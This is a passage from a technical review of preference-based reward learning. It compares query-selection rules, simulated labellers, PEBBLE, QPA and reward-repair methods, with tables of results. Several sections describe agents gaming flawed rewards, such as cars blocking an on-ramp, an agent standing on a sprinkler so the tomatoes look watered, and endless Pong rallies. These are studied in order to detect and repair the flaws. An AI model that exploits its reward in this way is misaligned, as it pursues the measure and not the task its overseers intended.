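- Uniform sampling draws pairs at random and sends them to the labeller.
- Ensemble disagreement asks several reward models for the probability that the labeller will prefer clip A, and keeps the pairs on which their predictions vary most. The 2017 method used this rule with three models.
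- Entropy sampling needs only one predictor and keeps the pairs with predictions closest to 50%.
- Coverage-based sampling joins the states of both clips into one long list of numbers and measures the distance between lists. It then picks pairs one at a time so that no candidate is far from a chosen pair.
- Hybrid sampling makes a shortlist by disagreement or entropy and applies the coverage rule to the shortlist.

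The coverage rule spreads labels over behaviour that the policy has already produced. Coverage in the theoretical sense also depends on what the policy will do after optimisation, which this rule doesn't predict.

Information gain is a more principled relative of disagreement. If p₁ to p_M are the predictions of M reward models for one pair, then

gain = H(average of p₁ … p_M) − average of H(p₁) … H(p_M)

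where H(p) is the entropy of a prediction, −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). It is 1 for an even bet and 0 for a certainty. The gain is large when each model is confident but the models contradict one another. Three made-up pairs show how the rules differ:

| Three models' predictions for A | Entropy of the average | Variance | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50%, 50% | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 30%, 50%, 70% | 1.00 | 0.027 | 0.08 |
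| 1%, 1%, 25% | 0.44 | 0.013 | 0.11 |

Entropy gives the first two pairs the same score, even though all three models assign even odds to the first, so its answer would provide no evidence about which model is right. Selecting by disagreement gives the second pair, while selecting by information gain gives the third, because an answer of A would favour one model over the other two by 25 to 1.

The way disagreement is measured can matter. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, count how many reward models rate each option in a pair higher. If a share p of the models rates the first option higher, the pair scores p(1 − p). With three models, this score is 0 if they all agree and 2/9 otherwise, so the rule amounts to a random choice among the pairs on which the models disagree.

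A selection rule can choose only from the pairs in its pool. In *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models*, Liu, Datta and colleagues (2023) generate the pool without running the robot. A planner simulates many action sequences in a learned model of the environment, keeps the best, samples new ones around them and repeats. They save trajectories from every round of planning, because those from the last round may look so alike that people would give unreliable answers. They then use information gain to select pairs from this mixture. In a small study, Shin and colleagues had six people answer 100 random comparisons each and ran the selection rules on those answers. Combining everyone's answers produced a better policy than most individuals' answers did, which they attribute to the larger pool.

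### Removing parts of the 2017 method

Christiano and colleagues tested their design by changing one part at a time and retraining. An error-free program supplied the labels. Each version received 700 labels and five runs on the robotics tasks, and 5,500 labels and three runs on Atari.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" reports that disagreement-based selection gave worse policies than random selection on some tasks, but doesn't say how many. With three to five runs per version, chance could explain some of the differences. The paper describes its disagreement rule as a crude approximation and says it would be better to estimate the value of the information in each answer, which is roughly what information gain does.

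Another version replaced the ensemble with a single reward model. It also had to choose pairs at random, because measuring disagreement requires more than one model. The fair comparison is therefore with the version that used an ensemble and random queries. Comparing the single-model version with the full method would mix the effect of averaging three models with the effect of choosing pairs by disagreement.

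Replacing clips with single frames made the results much worse on the robotics tasks, and matching the results from clips would have taken many more comparisons. A robotics clip covers 15 to 60 timesteps, so each answer constrains the reward of many states, whereas an answer about two frames constrains only two. The experiments didn't include this change on Atari, where the reward model needs four frames. Human labellers also take more time to judge longer clips.

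In one test, the program reported each clip's true total reward instead of comparing clips, and the reward model learned to predict these totals. Comparisons worked much better on the robotics tasks, even though a pair of totals shows both which clip is better and by how much. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the rewards varied too much in scale for the model to predict them well. On Atari, where they reduced each reward to little more than its sign, neither kind of label was consistently better. A label's usefulness evidently depends on whether the network can learn from it, as well as on how much information it contains.

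### B-Pref and its six labellers

The 2017 experiments used a program that never errs. In B-Pref, Lee and colleagues test six programs, five of which depart from this ideal in one way each:

| Labeller | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Always picks the clip with the higher total reward |
| Stoc | Picks at random, with the Bradley–Terry probabilities |
| Mistake | Answers like Oracle, then flips 10% of the answers |
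| Skip | Discards a pair if both clips earn too little |
| Equal | Calls a tie if the two totals are close |
| Myopic | Gives more weight to the end of each clip |

The threshold for both "too little" and "close" is 10% of what the current policy earns on average over a clip of the same length, so it rises as the policy improves. The Myopic labeller multiplies each reward by 0.9 for every step between it and the end of the clip. A reward ten steps from the end counts for 35% of its value, and one at the first step of a 50-step clip counts for less than 1%.

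The benchmark has two walking tasks, one with a two-legged robot (Walker) and one with a four-legged robot (Quadruped), and two robot-arm tasks. Each condition has ten runs, and the reported result is the average of the middle half, which limits the influence of outliers.

PEBBLE and Preference PPO both did fairly well with the Oracle, Skip and Equal labellers, but often did badly with Mistake and Stoc. PEBBLE did better than Preference PPO in most of the environments, especially on the robot-arm tasks. Stoc does damage because its answers are less informative. When two clips differ by 1 in total reward, it picks the worse one 27% of the time, and early in training many pairs may be closer than that. A mismatch between the reward model's formula and the answers can't be the main problem, because the formula describes exactly this kind of labeller.

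On Quadruped, the Equal and Skip labellers produced better policies than Oracle. A likely reason for Equal's advantage is that it labels two almost equally good clips as a tie, which pulls their scores together. Oracle picks a winner unless the clips are exactly tied, so the loss pushes their scores apart. Ties also occurred on Atari whenever neither clip contained any reward, and Christiano and colleagues write that such answers still carry significant information if they aren't too common.

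These comparisons between labellers all used disagreement sampling, so they can't show whether selecting pairs this way makes wrong answers more harmful. It could, for instance, if a mistake about an unusual pair has no similar pairs to correct it.

Lee and colleagues compared the selection rules on Quadruped, training PEBBLE with 1,000 or 2,000 comparisons. The uncertainty-based rules, disagreement and entropy, gave better policies than uniform sampling. The coverage-based rules did no better than uniform sampling and took longer to run. With the Equal labeller and 2,000 comparisons, the uncertainty-based rules led to more ties than the other rules but still produced policies that earned more reward.

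This fits the theory, because a tie between two very different gaits still shows how much speed is worth relative to balance. The coverage rule is based on differences in raw joint positions and velocities, many of which may have nothing to do with the reward, so two clips of the same gait, half a stride apart, could count as very different.

This result is the best evidence here for uncertainty-based selection, because it is based on ten runs per selection rule and a measured difference in the policy's return. But it comes from one task and one training algorithm, and Lee and colleagues conclude that the effects of design choices vary with the task.

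### When more labels still help

A good selection rule has the same effect as collecting more labels, so it can only help where more labels would. On the 2017 robotics tasks, training with 700 labels nearly matched training on the true reward, and 1,400 simulated labels did slightly better. If a selection rule made each label as useful as 1.5 labels, 700 labels would work like 1,050, but there would be little room for a visible gain because performance was already close to that of the true reward.

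Results varied more across Atari games. With 3,300 simulated labels, policies came close to or matched direct training on BeamRider and Pong. They never did on Breakout, though the score rose from about 20 to 50 with enough labels. A selection rule has much more room to improve results on a game like Breakout.

B-Pref also varies the budget, from 500 to 2,000 comparisons for walking and from 10,000 to 20,000 for the robot arm. It keeps the number of labelling sessions fixed and changes the number of pairs in each. Because the budgets differ so much between the two kinds of task, a budget or a conclusion about selection from one may not apply to the other.

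### Better reward models, similar policies

All the uncertainty-based rules depend on a good estimate of the reward model's uncertainty, and an ensemble of three or five networks gives only a rough one. Zhou and Biyik (2026) try to improve this estimate in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*. Their method, PreferenceEKF, lets the network's weights change only along 200 directions and tracks a bell-shaped probability distribution over how far they move along each one. After each answer, an extended Kalman filter, a standard tracking algorithm from robotics, shifts and narrows the distribution. Drawing 100 plausible reward models from this distribution takes little compute, which makes information gain practical for neural networks.

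The experiments used 12 tasks from D4RL, a collection of datasets for offline reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns only from recorded experience. Each reward model started with 8 labelled pairs and then received 60 more from a pool of 150,000. The simulated labeller gave the wrong answer about 5–15% of the time. The main measure was the log-likelihood of 3,000 held-out answers, meaning the average logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to each actual answer.

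Choosing pairs by information gain helped some learners much more than others. Zhou and Biyik summarise each learning curve by its normalised area, which is higher when a learner improves early. An ensemble of five networks gained 0.12 over random queries, and two other methods of estimating uncertainty gained 0.04 and 0.03. PreferenceEKF gained only 0.01, which could be chance (p = 0.077). Dropout, which estimates uncertainty by switching off random parts of one network, lost 0.02. PreferenceEKF still scored 0.05 higher overall than the ensemble. Most of this advantage came from learning more from the pairs it received, since it did almost as well with random ones.

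When PreferenceEKF chose queries by disagreement or entropy instead of information gain, it no longer beat its own random version. Disagreement did especially badly on two of the 12 tasks, and it had also hurt performance on some tasks in 2017. When a crowd of people answered the queries instead of a program, no method's chosen queries beat random ones.

The differences between reward models could be large. In a smaller test with three seeds and five sampled models per method, the final log-likelihood was −0.22 for PreferenceEKF, −0.52 for the ensemble and −0.77 for dropout. These correspond to typical probabilities of 80%, 60% and 46% for the correct answer. Dropout did worse than always predicting 50%, which would score −0.69.

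Zhou and Biyik then used the learned rewards to label the recorded experience and trained policies on it with implicit Q-learning, an offline algorithm, using five seeds. On average over the 12 tasks, the policies from all the actively trained reward models performed about equally well, and they matched the policies trained on the true reward or did slightly worse. The large differences in log-likelihood between the reward models had almost no effect on the return.

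This result compares actively trained reward models with one another, so it is evidence about better reward models rather than better queries. An average over 12 tasks can also hide gains on some and losses on others. More basically, it is unclear whether a bad reward would have produced a bad policy on these tasks.

### Tasks that tolerate a wrong reward

Shin and colleagues tested this directly on D4RL. They replaced every reward in a dataset with zero, or with the dataset's average reward, and trained offline as usual. Neither replacement says anything about which behaviour is good. Some of their results, averaged over three seeds, were:

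| Dataset | True reward | Average everywhere | Zero everywhere | Random policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 4,096 | 3,984 | 3,898 | −286 |
| Hopper, medium | 1,152 | 1,193 | 964 | 18 |
| Maze, U-shaped | 104 | 57 | 55 | 50 |
| Maze, medium | 135 | 31 | 35 | 45 |

On the HalfCheetah dataset, the robot runs almost as well with no reward information as with the true reward. The algorithm in these runs, advantage-weighted regression, copies the actions in the dataset and gives more weight to those that led to more reward. If every reward is zero, all actions get the same weight and the algorithm imitates the data, which is enough when the recorded behaviour is already good. In the maze datasets, the agent travels to random places, so a policy needs a reward to learn which place to reach.

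Shin and colleagues looked for tasks where the reward matters by measuring how far the score fell when they replaced the reward with the best uninformative alternative. They divided this drop by the whole range of scores. For the medium maze, the result is (135 − 45) / (135 − 31), or 86%. Only 5 of the 17 datasets reached their threshold of 20%.

The 12 tasks in the 2026 study include HalfCheetah and Hopper as well as mazes, so some of them probably can't be used to tell a good reward model from a poor one. This isn't certain, because Shin and colleagues didn't test implicit Q-learning, though that algorithm also extracts its policy by weighted imitation. Similar returns would be evidence against a benefit from better reward models only on tasks where a constant reward does clearly worse.

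On the five sensitive datasets, Shin and colleagues compared selection rules by the return of the final policy. A score of 100 equals training on the true reward and 0 equals a random policy:

| Dataset | Random queries | Ensemble disagreement | Ensemble information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, U-shaped | 78 | 94 | 89 |
| Maze, medium | 72 | 86 | 71 |
| HalfCheetah, random data | 96 | 114 | 101 |
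| Traffic merging | 110 | 89 | 92 |
| Kitchen robot | 80 | 105 | 159 |

Disagreement-based selection beats random queries on four of the five tasks. The paper's discussion reports a win on all five, but its table shows random queries ahead on traffic merging. The tests used only 10 to 15 comparisons for the mazes and 200 for HalfCheetah, and extra information should be most valuable when labels are this scarce. Dropout-based selection did worse than random queries on most of the five tasks, which again suggests that choosing pairs by a poor estimate of uncertainty is worse than choosing them at random.

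Three seeds are too few to trust gaps of 15 points, as another result in the same paper shows. On the HalfCheetah dataset recorded from an expert policy, rewards of zero worked as well as the true reward, so the choice of queries should hardly matter. Yet choosing queries by disagreement scored 176, and choosing them at random scored 104. Chance is the simpler explanation for that gap, though some of it may be real, since a learned reward can guide training better than the true one. The maze results may be less noisy, but they need more runs before anyone can rely on the gains.

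Shin and colleagues also built tasks in which imitation can't succeed. In one, a cart has to keep a pole upright, but the data come from 1,000 episodes of random actions. The pole was upright and in view for 23 of 200 timesteps in the data, and for 111 after the policy was trained on comparisons. In another, the policy learned to circle an open maze, although no clip in the data showed a full circle. Tasks like these would be a much better test of selection rules, because almost everything the policy does well must come from the learned reward.

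### Why more informative queries may not improve the policy

Insensitive tasks and generous label budgets explain some of the null results, but not why selection made policies worse on some tasks in 2017. The way experimenters measure information may be part of the reason. Log-likelihood depends on the absolute size of the gaps between scores, whereas the best policy depends only on their relative sizes. Suppose the labeller prefers A to B 95% of the time. A reward model with the correct gap has an average log-likelihood of −0.20 on this pair. A model that shrinks every reward to a third of its correct size predicts 73% and gets −0.37. This difference is bigger than most of the gains from active selection, yet both reward models have the same best policy.

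The rules also treat all uncertainty as equally worth removing. Suppose the reward models agree on how to rank different ways of walking but disagree about whether it's worse to fall forwards or backwards. Disagreement and information gain will both select clips of falls. The labels will make the reward model more accurate on held-out pairs but won't help a policy that already walks. Random selection would have included more comparisons of walking, where a small error in the reward model could still change the policy's gait.

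The opposite failure is harder to detect. If the policy later finds a way of moving that the reward model overrates, the useful comparison is one that shows this movement. Several reward models trained on the same answers may all overrate it, so their predictions will be similar and the rule won't select the pair. The movement may also be missing from the candidate clips because the policy hadn't yet produced it when the experimenters filled the pool. In that case, no selection rule can help, however well it estimates uncertainty, and the outcome depends on whose behaviour goes into the pool and when.

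## Simulated-labeller experiments on whose behaviour to sample, and when

Christiano and colleagues tested collecting and labelling all the clips at the start of training. In this version, called "no online queries", the simulated labeller answered almost as many comparisons as in the full method. The policy then trained against a reward model that received no new labels.

The resulting policies did poorly. On Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots.

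An untrained Pong player loses nearly every point, so the early clips probably contained many lost points and very few won ones. Suppose the reward model correctly gives −1 for losing a point but gives 0 instead of +1 for winning one. An agent that wins a game 21–6 then has a true return of +15 but a learned return of −6. An agent that rallies for ever has a true and learned return of 0, so training favours the endless rally over the win.

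More labels from the same stage wouldn't have helped much, because untrained players don't produce rallies. The early clips showed how the early policy behaved, and they covered less of the policy's behaviour as it improved. A comparison between a rally and a won point could have corrected the reward, but the labeller had stopped answering by the time the policy could produce either. Christiano and colleagues conclude that people need to give feedback during reinforcement learning rather than all at once beforehand.

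### Old clips, new policy

Querying the labeller throughout training doesn't guarantee that the queries are about the current policy's behaviour. PEBBLE takes its clips from stored experience, some of which may come from much earlier versions of the policy. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this mismatch is why cleverly chosen queries often do little better than random ones.

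A small navigation task illustrates this. An agent starts at the point (1, 1) of a flat square and has to reach (10, 10) as quickly as possible. Each step can change each coordinate by up to 1, so the best route is a diagonal of nine steps. The hidden reward is minus the distance to the goal. PEBBLE received only eight comparisons, one at a time, between clips of five steps.

Hu and colleagues trained an agent to reach a goal, choosing clips for comparison at random, by ensemble disagreement, or by a rule that uses only recent clips. Random selection and disagreement typically picked clips of places the current policy no longer visited. With recent clips, the agent learned to reach the goal much more effectively. For example, if the agent has already learned to leave its starting corner but now gets lost halfway, comparing two clips from near the corner may improve the reward model there,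 but it doesn't help the agent decide which way to turn.

Under their rule, the program keeps the last ten trajectories and draws random pairs of clips from them, whereas the standard PEBBLE settings keep the last hundred. An episode in the walking tasks lasts 1,000 steps, and on three of those tasks the labeller answers ten questions every 20,000 steps. Ten trajectories therefore cover the most recent half of the time since the previous labelling session, while a hundred cover the last five intervals between sessions.

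A short bound gives the reasoning. Let ε be the reward model's average error over the states and actions that the current policy visits. Let α be the average error that the algorithm makes when it estimates the policy's long-run value from the learned reward. Then the average error in the value, measured against the true reward, is at most

ε / (1 − γ) + α

where γ is the discount factor, which sets how much a reward one step later counts. With γ at 0.99, an average error of 0.01 in the reward can contribute up to 1 to the error in the value. Errors in states that the policy never visits don't appear at all. (The proof assumes that the mix of states the policy visits stays the same from one step to the next.)

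The bound covers only how well the algorithm evaluates its current policy. To improve that policy, the algorithm must also evaluate actions the policy rarely takes, and recent clips include those only if the policy keeps exploring. SAC, the algorithm inside PEBBLE, encourages exploration with a bonus for varied actions. Hu and colleagues removed the bonus and found that it was important to their method's performance.

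### What the choice of clips contributes

Hu and colleagues call their full method QPA, for query-policy alignment. They tested it on nine simulated tasks with an error-free labeller and five runs each. The walking tasks report true return and the robot-arm tasks the success rate:

| Task | Labels | PEBBLE | QPA | SAC on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walk | 100 | 389 | 803 | 949 |
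| Walker, run | 100 | 234 | 468 | 832 |
| Cheetah, run | 100 | 521 | 653 | 812 |
| Quadruped, walk | 1,000 | 491 | 670 | 925 |
| Quadruped, run | 1,000 | 410 | 496 | 660 |
| Humanoid, stand | 10,000 | 385 | 467 | 503 |
| Unlock a door | 2,000 | 74% | 80% | 100% |
| Open a drawer | 3,000 | 58% | 65% | 92% |
| Open a door | 3,000 | 80% | 84% | 100% |

Averaged over the first six tasks, the normalised return rises from 0.54 to 0.77. The gain is far larger than the variation between runs on Walker, walk, but not on Quadruped, walk, where returns have a standard deviation of about 300 for both methods. The robot-arm gains of five to seven points could easily be due to chance. PEBBLE's standard deviation of 40 points on door opening is what four successful runs and one complete failure would produce. QPA also needed a longer memory on the three robot-arm tasks, of 30 or 60 trajectories instead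 of ten.

QPA differs from PEBBLE in more than the age of the clips:

- PEBBLE trains three reward models and picks the pairs on which they disagree. QPA trains one and picks at random.
- QPA takes half of each batch for training the policy from the last ten trajectories. PEBBLE samples its whole stored history evenly.
- QPA cuts each labelled pair of 50-step clips into 20 pairs of shorter ones, about 35 to 45 steps long, and gives each of them the original label.

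The table therefore can't show the effect of recent clips alone. In other experiments in the same paper, Hu and colleagues came closer to isolating it by adding only the recent-clip rule to PEBBLE, and found much higher returns on Walker-walk, Walker-run and Cheetah-run. They also calculated how probable the actions in the labelled clips were under the current policy. This probability was low with ordinary PEBBLE and much higher with recent clips, as expected if the explanation is right.

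The next experiment added QPA's three main changes to PEBBLE step by step. Choosing recent clips for labelling helped, but QPA also needed its new way of sampling training batches to reach full performance. The new sampling method alone gave a slight improvement on some tasks. Cutting up the labelled clips usually helped.

Hu and colleagues ran the best test of whether a clip's age matters. They changed only the source of the queries in the complete method, keeping the training batches, the extra short clips and the number of labels the same. When they drew 20% or 50% of the pairs from the whole stored history, the return on the locomotion tasks fell, which is good evidence that querying old clips wastes labels. Old clips may contain good behaviour that the policy has since forgotten, but a random draw finds it only by luck.

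Sampling only very recent clips also has a drawback, which is repetition. On the Quadruped tasks, each labelling session covers 100 pairs of 50-step clips, or 10,000 steps. The last ten trajectories contain exactly that many steps, so many clips drawn from them must overlap. If clips came from only the last five, each step would appear twice on average. Hu and colleagues tried sampling from the last 5, 10 and 50 trajectories. On the Quadruped run task, using 50 removed the improvement, but using 5 was not reliably better than using 10, perhaps because the two clips in a pair were too similar for their comparison to be informative when drawn from only 5 trajectories.

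### When the problem reaches PPO

PPO largely avoids query-policy misalignment if the labelled clips come from the rollouts it has just gathered. Hu and colleagues describe the problem as absent from on-policy methods. All the gains above were measured in runs with SAC, and a project that uses PPO and labels its current rollouts probably has most of the benefit already.

The problem also arises when clips are old for another reason. In B-Pref, Lee and colleagues describe a set-up that stores all experience in an annotation buffer and draws query pairs from it. With such a buffer, labellers in a PPO run would compare clips from old policies, as they do in PEBBLE.

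Slow labelling also makes clips stale. PPO's clipping removes the incentive to raise an action's probability by more than about 20% on one batch, but these changes compound. An action with a probability of 5% that gains 20% on each of ten batches ends up at 31%. If an answer takes ten batches to come back, its clips show a policy that took this action about a sixth as often as the current one does. Long gaps between labelling sessions have the same effect. If labelling ends well before PPO does, the reward model is in the same position as the one in the Pong experiment, although it will have been trained on clips from more of the policy's development.

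### The first clips

Before training starts, there is no current policy whose behaviour is worth labelling, so the first clips have to come from elsewhere. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues used clips from a random policy for a quarter of the robotics labels and for 500 of the 5,500 Atari labels. They didn't vary these shares, so their results don't show whether a quarter is too many.

Lee and colleagues give a reason for thinking that it is. A random policy neither reaches many different states nor does anything coherent, so the labeller compares one kind of twitching with another and can't communicate much about the task. PEBBLE therefore has an exploration phase before the first query. During this phase, the policy ignores the reward model and tries to maximise the entropy of the states it visits,

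H(s) = −average of log p(s)

where p(s) is how often it visits state s. Suppose a robot can be either on its back or on its feet. If it spends 90% of its time on its back, the entropy is 0.33. If it divides its time equally between the two, the entropy is 0.69, the maximum. The policy therefore has an incentive to find whatever it has rarely done before. The phase is short. In the runs by Hu and colleagues it lasted 9,000 steps, or nine episodes of the walking tasks, and needed no labels.

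Another option is to start from demonstrations. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, first train the policy to imitate recorded examples of the task, so the first comparisons already show purposeful play. Lee and colleagues object that good demonstrations are often too expensive to obtain. Demonstrations may also be too uniform. If the first policy imitates a competent player, the early clips will contain few serious failures, and the reward model may have to extrapolate to score them. An exploration phase produces varied behaviour, but perhaps none that resembles success.

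B-Pref can't show whether the exploration phase improves the final policy, because Lee and colleagues used it with every method in their main comparison, including the policies trained on the true reward.

### Spreading the labels over the run

After the first clips, the 2017 robotics runs collected labels at a rate proportional to

2,000,000 / (T + 2,000,000)

where T is the number of frames so far. The number of labels up to frame T is then proportional to log(1 + T / 2,000,000). Suppose a run lasts 10 million frames. The share of the later labels that arrives in the first 2 million frames is log 2 / log 6, or 39%. With a budget of 700 labels, of which 175 come before training, the schedule looks like this:

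| Frames | Decaying rate | Constant rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 175 | 175 |
| 0–2 million | 203 | 105 |
| 2–4 million | 119 | 105 |
| 4–6 million | 84 | 105 |
| 6–8 million | 65 | 105 |
| 8–10 million | 53 | 105 |

Under the decaying schedule, 54% of the labels are for behaviour from the untrained policy or the first fifth of the run. The last fifth gets 53 labels, half as many as it would at a constant rate. That is a small number if the policy learns a new behaviour late in the run, but the labelling rate never falls to zero. The Atari experiments use the same formula with a constant of 5 million, so their labelling rate falls more slowly.

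Human labellers don't keep to such schedules exactly. Progress on the Hopper robotics task was irregular in the run with human labels, which Christiano and colleagues attribute to a contractor departing from the usual schedule. They also suggest that uneven labelling concentrates the labels on narrow parts of the policy's behaviour, which could explain some of the gap between results with human and simulated labels on Atari.

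Lee and colleagues compared three schedules with the same total number of questions, using PEBBLE with an error-free labeller and ten runs per condition. Under the constant schedule, the labeller answers the same number of questions in every session. The decaying schedule starts with twice as many and then reduces the number, while the increasing schedule starts with half as many and then raises it. The learning curves differed little in most environments, and they judge the two varying schedules to be, if anything, less effective than the constant one.

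This doesn't contradict the Pong result, because all three schedules keep collecting labels as the policy changes. If every stage of training gets some labels, it apparently matters little whether the early stages get twice as many or half as many. But the test covers only schedules whose labelling rate changes fairly moderately. In the worked example, the decaying rate starts at 2.8 times its average, on top of the 175 labels from before training. None of the three schedules tests the theoretical suggestion of collecting extra labels both early and late.

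Some evidence suggests that when labelling ends also matters. On the Quadruped tasks, QPA at first learned faster than SAC trained on the true reward, but it stopped improving after the last label. When Hu and colleagues allowed more labels and spread them throughout training, QPA ended above SAC on the Quadruped run task. Because both the number and timing of the labels changed, it's unclear how much of the improvement came from the timing.

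### Comparing the policy with something else

Recent clips show what the policy does, but not what it could do instead. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, study a case where this matters a good deal. A person has already written a reward function, but it has a flaw that the policy exploits. Comparisons then supply a correction g, and the policy trains on

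repaired reward = written reward + g

Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR) also needs a reference policy, such as one that imitates a few expert demonstrations. In each round, PPO trains a policy on the current reward. PBRR then collects trajectories from this policy and the reference policy, and the simulated labeller compares every trajectory from one with every trajectory from the other. With 19 trajectories from each policy, this gives 19 × 19 = 361 labelled pairs. In the largest environment, 79 from each give 6,241 pairs. The labeller picks the better trajectory in a pair with the Bradley–Terry probability.

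The four environments all reward the wrong thing at first. In a traffic simulation, for example, the written reward is the average speed of all vehicles, and the self-driving cars learn to block an on-ramp so that nobody can slow down the motorway. The others involve pandemic restrictions, insulin doses and a small grid on which an agent waters tomatoes. The methods differ in what they start from and what they compare:

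| Method | Starting reward | Pairs for the labeller |
|---|---|---|
| PBRR | Written reward | Current policy against reference policy |
| Residual reward model | Written reward | Current policy only, most uncertain pairs |
| Online RLHF | None | Current and reference policies, most uncertain pairs |

Two more methods compare the current policy with the reference but also penalise the policy for moving away from the reference during PPO training. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use PPO to train the policy in every method, so differences in return come mainly from reward modelling and data collection and, for those two methods, from the penalty.

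After two rounds of corrections, PBRR's policies performed much better than the others in three environments and matched online RLHF's in the traffic simulation. By the end, no method beat PBRR in any environment. Each condition had only three runs, but outside the traffic simulation PBRR was significantly better than every alternative at some point. Its policies also outperformed the reference policies.

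The tomato grid shows how sampling only from the current policy can go wrong. Stepping on a sprinkler makes the tomatoes look watered, so under the written reward the agent walks to the sprinkler, passing some tomatoes on the way, and stays there. The residual reward model is trained only on comparisons between trajectories like these, and the labeller prefers the ones that pass more tomatoes. The model therefore raises the reward for that part of the grid, and the next policy goes there again. The policy doesn't improve, even with up-to-date queries, because no trajectory visits the tomatoes in the other half and so no comparison can show that they are valuable.

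Recent clips can still work well in other settings. *Residual Reward Models for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Cao and colleagues, 2025) used the same approach and got strong results on robot tasks. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the written rewards in that paper had already taught the policy much of the task, so its own behaviour included some better examples to find.

Online RLHF failed on the grid in another way. After 1,800 comparisons, its reward model had learned that entering a tomato square is good, because trajectories with more tomato squares had always been preferred. The true reward counts only the first visit to each tomato, but the new policy stepped onto one tomato again and again, because the earlier trajectories had provided no evidence that repeat visits were worth less. The policy's return fell and rose again as new labels arrived, so stopping labelling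 while it was low would have produced a poor policy.

A comparison with a reference policy helps most when the written reward overrates one thing in particular. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove this for a problem with a single decision. Suppose there are 100 options and the policy picks the one that the written reward overrates. A random pair has a 2 in 100 chance of including that option, so random sampling takes 50 comparisons on average to test it. PBRR always includes the policy's choice, so it tests that option in the first comparison. In their example, the written reward ranks the best option second, so this single correction is enough.

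The advantage disappears once the policy reliably beats the reference. Every answer then matches the reward function's prediction, so PBRR leaves the function unchanged even if a third option would be better. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give a small example where PBRR therefore settles on a policy that is better than the reference but not the best. However, PBRR doesn't need a good reference to get started, and it still matched or beat the other methods with a randomly initialised reference policy.

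PBRR's success comes partly from its choice of pairs and partly from its loss function. When the written reward ranks a pair correctly, a penalty keeps the correction for both trajectories near zero. When it ranks them wrongly, the penalty applies only to the preferred trajectory, so the model mostly lowers the score of the worse one. Training on the same pairs with the ordinary loss gave lower and less stable returns in all four environments. On the grid, good pairs were even harmful with the ordinary loss, because it raised the reward for everything the reference policy did, and the new policies copied it and stopped exploring. In the reverse test, the residual reward model used the new loss, but its pairs still came only from its own policy. It used its labels less efficiently than PBRR in every environment except the traffic simulation.

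In the same paper, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also tested PEBBLE's exploration phase with PPO by adding it to online RLHF. PBRR still did better early on in every environment except traffic. Their explanation is that most states in these environments are bad. Most ways of dosing insulin harm the patient, so clips of varied treatments give little information about how to treat someone well. For a walking robot, by contrast, unusual movements may be progress towards walking.

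### How much each decision is worth

The runs by Hu and colleagues with different budgets make it possible to express an improvement in sampling as a number of labels:

| Task | QPA | PEBBLE |
|---|---|---|
| Walker, walk | 672 with 60 labels | 571 with 150 labels |
| Cheetah, run | 529 with 60 labels | 499 with 140 labels |
| Quadruped, run | 404 with 600 labels | 410 with 1,000 labels |

QPA did as well as or better than PEBBLE even when PEBBLE had 1.7 to 2.5 times as many labels. Recent clips account for only part of this advantage, because QPA also changed the training batches and added extra short clips. QPA chose its clips at random, while PEBBLE chose them by disagreement, so QPA's changes together more than made up for its simpler selection rule.

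When there are too few labels for the task, adding more can raise returns much more than better sampling does. On Humanoid, stand, both methods failed with 5,000 labels, with PEBBLE returning 28 and QPA 79. With 10,000 labels, PEBBLE reached 385 and QPA 467. Doubling the number of labels raised each method's return by more than 350, while switching from PEBBLE to QPA raised it by at most 82.

The shape of the schedule had a much smaller effect than any of this, at least within the range that Lee and colleagues tried. Ending the labels too early matters more, because in the Pong runs it changed what the agent was trying to do. For a designer using PPO, the exact schedule is therefore less important than continuing to collect labels until the policy stops changing. It is less clear how quickly clips lose their value under PPO, because the direct tests of clip age all use SAC, and Hatgis-Kessell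 and colleagues varied which policies the labeller saw rather than how old the clips were.

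## Tests that train a new policy on the finished reward model

In most of the experiments so far, the policy trained while labels were still coming in, so it never had to learn the whole task from the final reward model. It might have learned to stand under an early version of the reward model, to walk under a later one, and to run under the last. A relearning test removes this history. Experimenters freeze the finished reward model, train a new policy on it from random weights, and compare the new policy's true return with the original policy's. This takes more computation but no new labels.

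The usual evaluation measures whether the whole process produced a good policy, while relearning measures whether the final reward model can be used to train a new policy from scratch. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) point out in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* that the difference may not matter to someone who only wants a policy for the training environment, because they can keep the policy and discard the reward model. It matters to someone who wants to train a different network architecture, switch to a stronger algorithm or reuse the reward model elsewhere. A stronger algorithm makes the test harder because it is better at finding behaviour that the reward model scores too highly. Serial language-model training also relies on a frozen reward model, but its policy starts from a trained language model instead of random weights.

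### HalfCheetah with more and less training

McKinney and colleagues used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot that earns reward for running forwards and loses some for motor effort. In every run, a simulated labeller compared 2,000 pairs of random 50-step clips over 50 rounds, choosing between clips with Bradley–Terry probabilities. The runs differed in how long SAC trained the policy between rounds, from 20,000 to 160,000 steps per round (1 million to 8 million in total). For each training length, they ran reward learning ten times, then trained five new policies on each frozen reward model, using SAC with the same settings.

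More training raised the original policy's return but lowered the return of the new policies. Ranking the reward models by the original policies' returns would therefore have put them in the wrong order.

To find out why, McKinney and colleagues plotted the true rewards of the labelled clips from example runs. With 8 million training steps, the clips were concentrated in high-reward behaviour, while with 1 million they were spread much more evenly over poor, middling and good behaviour. If the robot needs about 500,000 steps to learn to run, 25 rounds of labels (1,000 comparisons) come from that learning period when training lasts 1 million steps, but only three rounds (120 comparisons) do when it lasts 8 million.

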